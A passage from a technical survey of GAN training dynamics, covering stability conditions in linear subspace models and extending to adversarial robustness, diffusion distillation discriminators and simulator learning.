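Each discriminator direction has d overlaps with the true features and d with the generator's columns. Near a resting point these 2d numbers evolve under

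J = [ τ(Λ − τνI),  −τPΛ̃ ;  τPᵀΛ,  (τ̃I − τS)Λ̃ − τ²νI ],

where the semicolon separates the upper blocks from the lower ones and ν is the average of η² for the real and the generated noise. The terms are those of the overlap equations. In each row, the block with Λ is the pull of real samples, the term with −τ and Λ̃ is the push of generated ones, and −τ²νI is the friction. The lower row also has τ̃Λ̃, because the generator follows the discriminator.

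The matrix J is the same for all d discriminator directions, so with 64 features one needs the eigenvalues of a 128 × 128 matrix instead of an 8,192 × 8,192 one. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the discriminator's overlaps fade after a small disturbance and the run returns to the set, though possibly to a slightly different point.

### When learning begins

At complete failure, P is zero, so the two blocks containing P vanish. The upper left block then has eigenvalues τ(λ − τν), one for each eigenvalue λ of Λ. If the generator learns more slowly than the discriminator, the lower right block is stable, and learning begins exactly when the largest λ exceeds τν.

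This condition does not depend on Λ̃, so wrong signal strengths in the generator can't prevent learning from starting, although they can change where it ends. In simulations, alignment rose once the largest eigenvalue of Λ passed the threshold. That shows learning in at least one direction, but weaker features may still be below the threshold.

### When recovery is stable

Suppose first that Λ and Λ̃ have the same eigenvectors, so that they commute. J then splits into a separate 2 × 2 block for each feature. For a feature with true strength λ, assumed strength λ̃ and generator alignment p, the block has rows

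(τ(λ − τν), −τpλ̃) and (τpλ, −(τ − τ̃)λ̃ − τ²ν).

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The trace condition is

τλ − (τ − τ̃)λ̃ < 2τ²ν.

For a feature strong enough to learn, the determinant condition is

p² > [(λ − τν)/(τλ)] · [τ − τ̃ + τ²ν/λ̃].

If the generator's strengths and noise level are correct, the determinant at p = 1 is always positive, and the trace condition becomes λ < 2τ²η²/τ̃. Together with the threshold for learning, this gives the matched interval

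τη² < λ < 2τ²η²/τ̃.

The earlier condition from Wang and colleagues can be written as a range of feature strengths, which is 0.8 to 8 for their successful run at η = 2.

Wang and colleagues also stated a condition for unequal strengths, but it contains only the trace test. When λ = 0.8, λ̃ = 0.2, τ = 0.5, τ̃ = 0.1 and η = 1, their inequality holds, since 0.32 ≤ 0.5 < 0.8. But the determinant at p = 1 is −0.0095, so perfect recovery is unstable.

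### Why underestimating a strong feature is harmful

If the generator has found a feature's exact direction but gives it too little variance, real samples still vary more than generated ones along that direction, by λ − λ̃. The discriminator can raise its objective by turning towards that direction. The generator can't remove the difference, because it can only rotate the feature's column, which already points the right way.

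Friction can keep recovery stable when the generator assumes signal strengths slightly below the true ones. If the generator learns very slowly (τ̃ close to 0), recovery is stable when λ − λ̃ is below τν. This limit is somewhat higher for a generator that learns faster. At the learning rates and noise level just used, the assumed strengths must exceed the following values.

| True strength | Minimum from the trace | Minimum from the determinant | Minimum for stable recovery |
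|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The generator can still align stably with the weak feature when it assumes a third of that feature's true strength, but for the strong feature it must assume more than half. If it assumes a strength below 1.00 for the strong feature, it has no stable alignment with that feature anywhere on the set, because the trace condition doesn't involve p.

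There is no matching upper limit when the generator is the slower player, but overestimating the strength makes poorer alignments stable. For the feature of strength 1.8, the lowest stable alignment is 0.88 if the assumed strength is correct and falls towards 0.76 as the assumed strength grows. Wang and colleagues found that runs with correct strengths stop at the lowest stable alignment. If runs with wrong strengths do the same, a large overestimate would leave the generator about 40° from the true feature instead of 28°.

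### Correct spectra, wrong orientation

Two matrices can have suitable eigenvalues and still be incompatible. Bond and Doğan illustrate this with true moments Λ = diag(0.8, 1.8) and a generator matrix Λ̃ whose eigenvalues stay at 0.5 and 2.1 while its eigenvectors rotate by an angle φ. The other settings are again τ = 0.5, τ̃ = 0.1 and η = 1, and the test applies to perfect recovery, P = S = I.

At 0° and 90° the matrices commute, so we can check each feature by hand. At 90° the generator assumes strength 0.5 for the strong feature. The entries of its block are 0.5(1.8 − 0.5) = 0.65, −0.5 · 0.5 = −0.25, 0.5 · 1.8 = 0.9 and −0.4 · 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.45. The trace is 0.20 and the determinant is −0.2925 + 0.225 = −0.0675. The same calculation applies to the other three blocks.

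| Angle | True strength | Assumed strength | Trace | Determinant | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.0325 | −0.15 ± 0.10i |
| 0° | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.44 | 0.2365 | −0.22 ± 0.43i |
| 90° | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.94 | 0.2565 | −0.47 ± 0.19i |
| 90° | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.0675 | 0.38 and −0.18 |

The largest real part is −0.15 at 0° and 0.38 at 90°, in agreement with the paper. In between, the determinant of the full 4 × 4 matrix works out as

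det J = 0.00769 − 0.025 sin²φ.

It reaches zero at sin²φ ≈ 0.307, or φ ≈ 33.7°, which is where Bond and Doğan place the loss of stability.

At that angle, the generator still gives the strong feature a variance of about 1.61, well above the minimum of 1.00 in the earlier table, so a check of the variances alone would not detect the instability. The instability also depends on the correlation between the generator's two signals, which the real signals lack.

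Simulations with n = 12,000 that started near perfect recovery closely followed the equations at all tested angles. They don't show a sharp jump at 33.7°, and the theory doesn't predict one. When the eigenvectors of J aren't at right angles, a disturbance can grow before it fades, so some amplification appears on the stable side too.

### Resting points where the discriminator stays aligned

Underestimation also creates resting points outside the set, where the discriminator keeps some overlap with the generator. Bond and Doğan call this partial alignment. They proved that if the generator is slower than the discriminator, such a point exists whenever the shortfall in variance, λ − λ̃, exceeds the friction threshold τν.

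For a true strength of 1.8 and an assumed strength of 0.5, solving the paper's equations gives a generator alignment of p = 0.98 and a generator–discriminator overlap of r = 0.67. The generator is about 10° from the true feature, closer than the 28° at which a generator with the correct strength would stop. The paper doesn't determine whether partial-alignment points are stable, but this one is stable in the one-feature equations because all three eigenvalues of its Jacobian have negative real parts. The generator can therefore still align closely with the feature when perfect recovery is unstable, although a run from a random start isn't guaranteed to reach this point.

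### How correlation makes weak features learnable

The threshold for learning applies to the eigenvalues of Λ, not to the variances of the individual signals. Suppose the threshold τν is 0.5 and there are four features whose signals each have variance 0.4. If the signals are uncorrelated, the GAN learns none of them. If every pair instead has covariance 0.2, the variance along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 is 0.4 + 3 · 0.2 = 1.0, twice the threshold.

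Bond and Doğan treat the general case Λ = D + ργγᵀ, where D is diagonal, γ is the direction of the shared variation and ρ is its strength. In the example, D is 0.2I, γ is (1, 1, 1, 1) and ρ is 0.2. Differences between class means have the same effect as correlations, because they also add terms of the form ργγᵀ to Λ.

The total variance of the four features is 1.6 with or without correlation. Correlation concentrates more of it in one direction. The three directions at right angles to that one have a variance of 0.2 each and remain unlearnable. The generator therefore learns what the four features have in common, but not the features separately.

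Too much correlation is harmful when the generator's signal strengths match the true ones. With τ = 0.5, τ̃ = 0.1 and η = 1, the matched interval ends at 5. Raising ρ to 1.2 gives each feature a variance of only 1.4, but the shared direction reaches 5, so perfect recovery is no longer strictly stable.

*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) found a related benefit outside GANs, for stochastic gradient descent on d-dimensional data with one easy and one hard direction. Training needs at least about d³ samples to start finding the hard direction when the signals are independent, but about d² log² d are enough when they are even slightly correlated. This result concerns the speed of learning, whereas the GAN threshold determines whether learning starts at all.

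### Image experiments

Bond and Doğan used images to compare several ways of choosing the generator's signal strengths. Their "informed" generator used variances from a separate PCA of each class. The class label determined which variances a generated sample used, but the discriminator never received the labels. On MNIST, they trained with 64 features for 120,000 steps and measured the Grassmann distance to a PCA reference computed from held-out images. They averaged the distances over ten runs.

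| Generator's strengths | Distance to the reference |
|---|---|
| Informed by class | 0.898 |
| Equal, with the same total | 1.025 |
| Informed values in shuffled order | 1.067 |
| Informed values shrunk to a quarter | 1.584 |
| Random between 0.5 and 5 | 1.911 |
| PCA of all classes together | 2.701 |

The informed generator beat the random one by 1.013 but the equal-strength one by only 0.127. Bond and Doğan rightly treat the smaller figure as the better estimate of what class information adds. That gap is still much larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.035 and 0.011. The informed generator also beat the random one on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, but that comparison can't separate the benefit of class information from the harm of assuming random strengths.

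The last row is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the theory. A PCA of the whole training set is the natural way to estimate the data's second moments, and the strengths it gave fit the held-out covariance best but produced the worst subspace. Learning speed probably explains much of this. In the equations, each generator column moves at a rate proportional to its assumed strength, so columns with small variances learn slowly. The Grassmann distance counts all 64 directions equally, while the covariance error depends mostly on the strongest ones.

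The ranking also depends on when training stops. Before about 60,000 steps, some baselines were ahead of the informed generator. Even at the end, the informed runs' generator–discriminator alignment, measured as ‖R‖/√d, averaged 0.972. This measure is 0 at every resting point on the set and 1 if the generator's columns are orthonormal and span the same subspace as the discriminator's. The best runs were therefore far from the equilibria whose stability the theory describes. They may have been close to a partial-alignment point or still moving, and the reported figures don't show which. The table is evidence that the assumed strengths affect training over a finite time, but not that they lead to different limits.

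## From linear subspaces to nonlinear GANs and other adversarial training

Most of the convergence theory in the earlier sections lets the step size shrink to zero. The subspace models instead keep the learning rates fixed and let the data dimension grow. The two kinds of analysis can give different answers about whether training is stable for the same GAN.

### Two limits of the same training run

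| | Small steps | Many dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Number of weights | Learning rates τ and τ̃, number of features d |
| Taken to a limit | Step size shrinks to 0 | Data dimension n grows, with steps of size τ/n |
| Variables in the equations | Every weight | Overlaps, about d² of them |
| What stays random | Nothing | Individual weights, but not the overlaps |
| Resting points | Usually one solution or a set of equivalent ones | A continuous set, most of it incorrect |
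| Learning rates | Only their ratio affects stability | Their size matters too, and small rates can destabilise recovery |
| Noise | Matters only if it changes the average objective | Sampling noise acts as friction |

The small-step and high-dimensional limits lead to different conclusions about the model of Wang and colleagues. When both learning rates fall together, the stabilising effect of sampling noise falls with their square, but the generator's destabilising effect falls only in proportion to them, so recovery eventually becomes unstable. A small-step analysis of this GAN would therefore find no stable alignment, however well the generator matches the data. Both conclusions are correct in their own limits, but a run with 5,000 dimensions and one real sample per step is closer to the high-dimensional limit.

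The analyses agree on other points. In both, the opposite signs of the coupling terms cause rotation, something has to damp it, and a slow generator helps, as in the two-time-scale results. (A third limit, in *A Mean-Field Analysis of Neural Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent for Functional Minimax Optimization* (2024), makes the networks infinitely wide while the steps shrink.)

Deterministic equations also leave out the small fluctuations near a fixed point. Rangriz studied these fluctuations for networks that learn one direction by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In phase retrieval, where the data give the size of each measurement but not its sign, the step size and noise level determine whether fluctuations are pulled back toward a fixed point or pushed away from it.

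Several of the subspace results depend on the model's simplicity. A few overlaps are enough because the generator is linear and the discriminator uses only a sample's projection onto a few directions. The reduction to second moments requires a quadratic score, and the friction requires noisy updates and a discriminator of fixed length. The finding that sampling noise can change which resting points are stable probably extends to other models, since Ben Arous and colleagues also found corrections from this noise in two-layer classifiers.

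### Games over several subspaces

Pictures of different objects are unlikely to lie near one common subspace. *Pursuit of a Discriminative Representation for Multiple Subspaces via Sequential Games* (Pai, Psenka and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each of k labelled classes has its own subspace. A linear encoder f maps the data to d-dimensional features, and a linear decoder g maps features back to data. The encoder also acts as the discriminator, and the decoder as the generator.

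The objective uses the coding rate of a feature matrix Z with n columns,

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ),

which estimates how much information it takes to store the features to precision ε. Let Q(f) be the rate for all the features together minus the average rate for the classes stored separately. Q is large when the classes occupy different directions. With two equally common classes, one direction each, d = 2 and ε = 1, it is 0.144 if the directions are at right angles and 0 if they coincide.

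A similar difference, C(f, g), compares each class's features with the features of its decoded copies, and is zero when their covariances match. The encoder moves first, maximising Q(f) + C(f, g) subject to a limit on the size of the features, and the decoder then minimises C(f, g).

Pai and colleagues proved that this game has a sequential equilibrium. At every such equilibrium, the encoder maps each class subspace to a subspace of the same dimension, the resulting subspaces are mutually orthogonal, and the decoded data span the original subspaces. The theorem requires at least two classes, data that span each subspace, a large enough feature space and a small enough ε. The class subspaces must also be linearly independent, meaning that no direction in one is a combination of directions in the others.

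The encoder moves first here, the reverse of the 2014 GAN, where the generator does. This order makes the adversarial part almost irrelevant to the solution, because the decoder can respond to any linear encoder with its pseudoinverse and make C zero. The encoder therefore just maximises Q. Pai and colleagues extended the theorem to nonlinear encoders and decoders, on the condition that the decoder can do equally well against every encoder. The equilibrium encoder again maximises Q alone.

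The theorem describes the game's equilibria but not how training behaves. In simulations with three subspaces of 3, 4 and 5 dimensions in a 50-dimensional space, training with 1,000 decoder steps per encoder step produced the predicted structure, even with a little noise. On MNIST the orthogonal structure was faint. Pai and colleagues note that one could also solve the linear problem directly, by running PCA on each class and making the results orthogonal. The game's advantage would be that it extends to curved data, which the linear theorem doesn't cover.

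### Sparse dictionaries without labels

Majumdar (2025), in *Dictionary—Transform Generative Adversarial Networks*, drops the labels. The generator computes Bz, where B is a matrix called a dictionary and at most s entries of z are nonzero. Each sample then combines at most s columns of B, so the samples lie on many small subspaces. The discriminator is a matrix T with rows of length 1, and the game is

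min over B of max over T of E[φ(Tx)] − E[φ(TBz)],

where φ adds up either the absolute values or the squares of the entries. (A further term only enforces the length of T's rows.)

Majumdar states that a Nash equilibrium exists and that B at equilibrium equals the true dictionary B₀, up to the order and signs of its columns. This result assumes that s is smaller than the data dimension, that every combination of up to s columns occurs and is linearly independent, that the columns of B₀ have length 1, and that the total size of B is at most a constant C. Majumdar also gives a theorem that sampling error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

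The existence proof contains an error. It treats the objective as convex in B, but the minus sign in front of the generator's term makes it concave. A small example that meets the assumptions shows that the theorem itself is false. Let the data lie on one line in the plane, so that B₀ is a vector of length 1, and let T be a single row t. With squares, the objective is proportional to

(t·B₀)² − (t·B)².

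The generator's best response to any t is to choose B along t with the maximum length C. If C is above 1, this makes the objective negative, but the discriminator can then raise it to at least zero by choosing t orthogonal to B, so there is no Nash equilibrium. If the generator moves first, the solutions are all multiples of B₀ with length between 1 and C, so the game identifies the line but not the scale.

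Squares cause a second problem when there are several columns. If the entries of z are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotating orthonormal columns among themselves leaves the objective unchanged but changes the dictionary. Bond and Doğan described the same limit on what second moments can identify. Majumdar reports stable recovery on synthetic mixtures with a training budget at which a standard GAN got worse, but these theorems can't explain that result.

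### Learning a deep generator layer by layer

Allen-Zhu and Li (2021) proved in *Forward Super-Resolution* that gradient training can learn a distribution produced by a deep nonlinear generator. They assume that an unknown ReLU network creates each image at several resolutions. Its first hidden layer determines a coarse image, and each later layer adds the detail for the next resolution. The learner receives every training image at all these resolutions, but not the random input that produced it.

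Each image consists of small patches, and a linear map with orthonormal columns turns a layer's hidden units into a patch. The main assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few hidden units are active in any patch and two units in the same patch are rarely active together. Units in different patches may depend on each other in any way, which allows complicated global structure. The number of layers is constant.

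Under these and some milder conditions, the algorithm learns a generator whose output is within ε of the true network's for almost every random input, after a suitable rotation of that input. The generator's Wasserstein-2 distance to the data is then also at most ε. Running time and sample size grow polynomially in d/ε, where d is the number of values in a patch.

For each resolution, starting with the coarsest, training proceeds as follows:

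1. A singular value decomposition of a truncated covariance gives a rough estimate of the output features.
2. A game trains the hidden layer. At the coarsest resolution, one discriminator checks how often and how strongly each unit is active, and another checks pairs of units. At higher resolutions, the discriminator checks whether the generator adds detail to a coarse patch in the same way as the data do.
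3. Another game refines the output features. Its discriminator compares the average patch among those in which a given feature is strongly present.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with a lower threshold for counting a feature as present.

Step 1 resembles the subspace learning of the earlier sections. Step 3 goes further, because averages over selected patches can distinguish individual sparse features, while an ordinary covariance matrix may determine only the subspace they span.

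The abstract describes this as "simply training" a GAN by stochastic gradient descent-ascent, which overstates the result. The proof uses a different specially designed discriminator for each task and periodically copies the generator's output weights into the discriminators. Allen-Zhu and Li say that analysing one discriminator throughout is an important open problem. Their experiments on church images support parts of the theory. The hidden units of a trained DCGAN were sparse although training did not require this, and the moments within patches began to match the data's after about 10 epochs. A discriminator's first layer also learned edge and colour detectors similar to the generator's output features.

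### Classifiers trained on worst-case inputs

"Adversarial training" often means something else: training a classifier on inputs that an adversary has changed slightly to cause mistakes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as a minimax problem. With ℓ for the classifier's loss on an input x with label y, the two objectives are

GAN: min over θ of max over ψ of E[log D_ψ(x)] + E[log(1 − D_ψ(G_θ(z)))]

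Robust classifier: min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)].

| | GAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising player | Generator network | Classifier network |
| Maximising player | Discriminator network | A separate change δ to each input |
| Who moves first | Generator | Classifier |
| Maximiser's state between steps | Weights carry over | New search for each batch |
| Goal | Generated samples match the data | Correct labels for all inputs within ε |

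Searching afresh for the maximiser's best reply at each step makes a large difference. In the game xy with y restricted to between −1 and 1, gradient descent-ascent with small steps moves away from the origin. If the maximiser instead plays its best reply each time, y is the sign of x, so the minimiser descends |x|. Each step then moves x towards 0 by the step size h, without rotation, until x is within h of the solution.

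Danskin's theorem justifies this method. If the inner maximum is unique and the function is smooth enough, the gradient of the maximum equals the function's gradient at the maximising point. Without uniqueness, the gradient at a single maximiser can point the wrong way. At x = 0, for example, every y is a maximiser, and following the gradient for y = 1 moves x away from the minimum. The version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) covers ties by combining the gradients of all maximisers, but it requires the loss to be convex in the weights, which a neural network's loss is not. The 2017 paper's smooth version doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks either, although that paper's experiments suggest that the method works reliably on them.

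So the general definitions of a sequential solution and a local minimax point apply to robust training. The guarantee that p_gen = p_data doesn't apply, because robust training has no generated distribution. The analysis of circling doesn't apply either, because the maximiser starts from scratch each time. GANs can't simply copy the method, since a nearly perfect discriminator gives the original GAN's generator almost no gradient.

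### Weak spots outside the data subspace

Low-dimensional data can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider inputs with d coordinates that lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, leaving ℓ directions unused. The gradient for the first-layer weights is always zero in those directions, so the weights' components there keep their random initial values and training never corrects the network's response to changes along them.

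If k of the network's m hidden units are active at a data point, the slope of the output in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

√(kℓ/(2md)).

For 784-pixel images confined to 32 dimensions, with half the units active, this is 0.49. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small change in one universal direction can flip the label of any data point, though the size of the change depends on the point. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units in this example. They call this requirement a technical limitation of the proof, and found similar effects in deeper networks.

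Starting with smaller weights reduces the slope, and a penalty on squared weights shrinks the leftover values at every step. In experiments with a three-layer network, smaller initial weights made it much harder to change a label by moving outside the subspace, but had almost no effect on changes within it. Smaller initial weights are therefore not enough to make the network robust to all perturbations.

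Unlike a model trained only on the data, a GAN discriminator also trains on generated samples, which can lie outside the data subspace and so update its weights in those directions. But once the generator matches data confined to a lower-dimensional set, the objective again puts little constraint on the discriminator's slope in directions where the data doesn't vary, as in the Dirac-GAN.

### Discriminators in fast diffusion models

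Recent generative models often use a discriminator to speed up diffusion through distillation, which trains a student network to do in one or a few passes what a diffusion model does in many. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys methods whose discriminator compares the student's output with real data or with the slower teacher's output. OSV, for example, compares the student's videos with real ones during pretraining and with the teacher's during distillation. In *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025), the discriminator compares videos made in n steps with videos made in n + 1 steps, which differ much less than the student's videos differ from those of a many-step teacher.

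Several developers report that a good starting point makes training more stable. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a relativistic discriminator, like R3GAN, and attributes better early stability to a generator whose first outputs are already meaningful. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) adds a round of adversarial pretraining because one-step distillation is so hard to stabilise. This fits the theory, whose guarantees mostly hold only near a solution, although a pretrained generator may not be close enough for them to apply.

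*Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes a family of image and video models whose training limits the size of gradients and adds noise to the images given to the discriminator. It reports that training was significantly more stable with this noise than with clean images. The added noise resembles the instance noise analysed for the Dirac-GAN.

Most of these systems combine the adversarial loss with other training. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trained a one-step image generator with an adversarial loss and a gradient penalty on the discriminator, using the teacher only for the initial weights. The generator, based on the diffusion model SDXL, reached an FID of 11.03, better than the multi-step teacher's. It matched the best score of a leading distillation method with less than a ninth of the training computation.

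The discriminator takes features from a fixed, pretrained image network as input. When Li and colleagues put an ordinary transformer on top of these features, training collapsed. A transformer with limits on how strongly it could amplify its input trained well, reaching an FID of 14.54, compared with 19.02 for a conventional convolutional design.

In a slower failure, image quality improved quickly, then later oscillated and declined. This happened when the discriminator received the features through a random mixing that was drawn once and kept, as in earlier GANs of this type. Li and colleagues think the generator and discriminator adapted too closely to that one mixing. When they replaced the mixing in a trained discriminator, the gap between its scores for real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. That alone is weak evidence, since a network trained on one mixing would be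 expected to fail on another. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps during training prevented the late decline, which is stronger evidence.

They also changed the R1 penalty. Their discriminator returns many scores per image, and the penalty usually applies only to the slope of the average score. If two scores have equal and opposite slopes, the average is flat and the penalty is zero, however steep each score is. They therefore penalise the slope of every score.

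### Simulators that a policy cannot exploit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by maximising reward. Training inside a learned simulator saves real-world trials, but the policy may exploit the simulator's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore propose the game

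min over simulators M̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where V_π is the expected total reward of π in the real world M or in the simulator. Searching all policies is expensive, so the practical algorithm uses a Wasserstein critic to find where the simulator's predictions are wrong, and collects more real data there.

Their convergence theorem concerns a regularised version of this data-collection game. One player chooses the simulator's transition probabilities P̂, and the other chooses a distribution d over the situations to test:

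L(P̂, d) = E_d[W(P, P̂)] − λ KL(d‖u).

P is the true dynamics, W is the Wasserstein distance and u is a default distribution. The payoff is convex in P̂ and concave in d, so with suitable convex and compact sets of choices it has a saddle point, which is a Nash equilibrium. The first term is linear in d, so the game would be convex-concave even without the regulariser. The regulariser makes the payoff strictly concave in d, so there is only one best reply to each simulator.

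If both players use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, their time-averaged strategies converge to an approximate saddle point. Dann and colleagues say this rules out cycling, which is true only of the averages. In the game xy, a run can circle the origin without ever approaching it, even though its average is close to zero. The convexity holds in the transition probabilities but not in the weights of the neural networks used in the experiments. Similarly, the 2014 GAN argument was convex in p_gen but not in θ.

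The experiments are still encouraging. On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary maximum-likelihood training. On the pendulum task, however, the average error over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator was less accurate outside the sensitive regions.

A stability test on a hopping robot varied the maximum weight that training could give to newly collected difficult cases. With weights capped at 3, the error in important regions was 0.077, compared with 0.119 when weights could reach 10 and 0.140 for maximum likelihood. Results also varied more between the five runs with the higher cap. Like the KL term, a low cap stops the adversary from concentrating too much on a few cases, so the result supports using the regulariser even though the theorem doesn't cover these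 networks.
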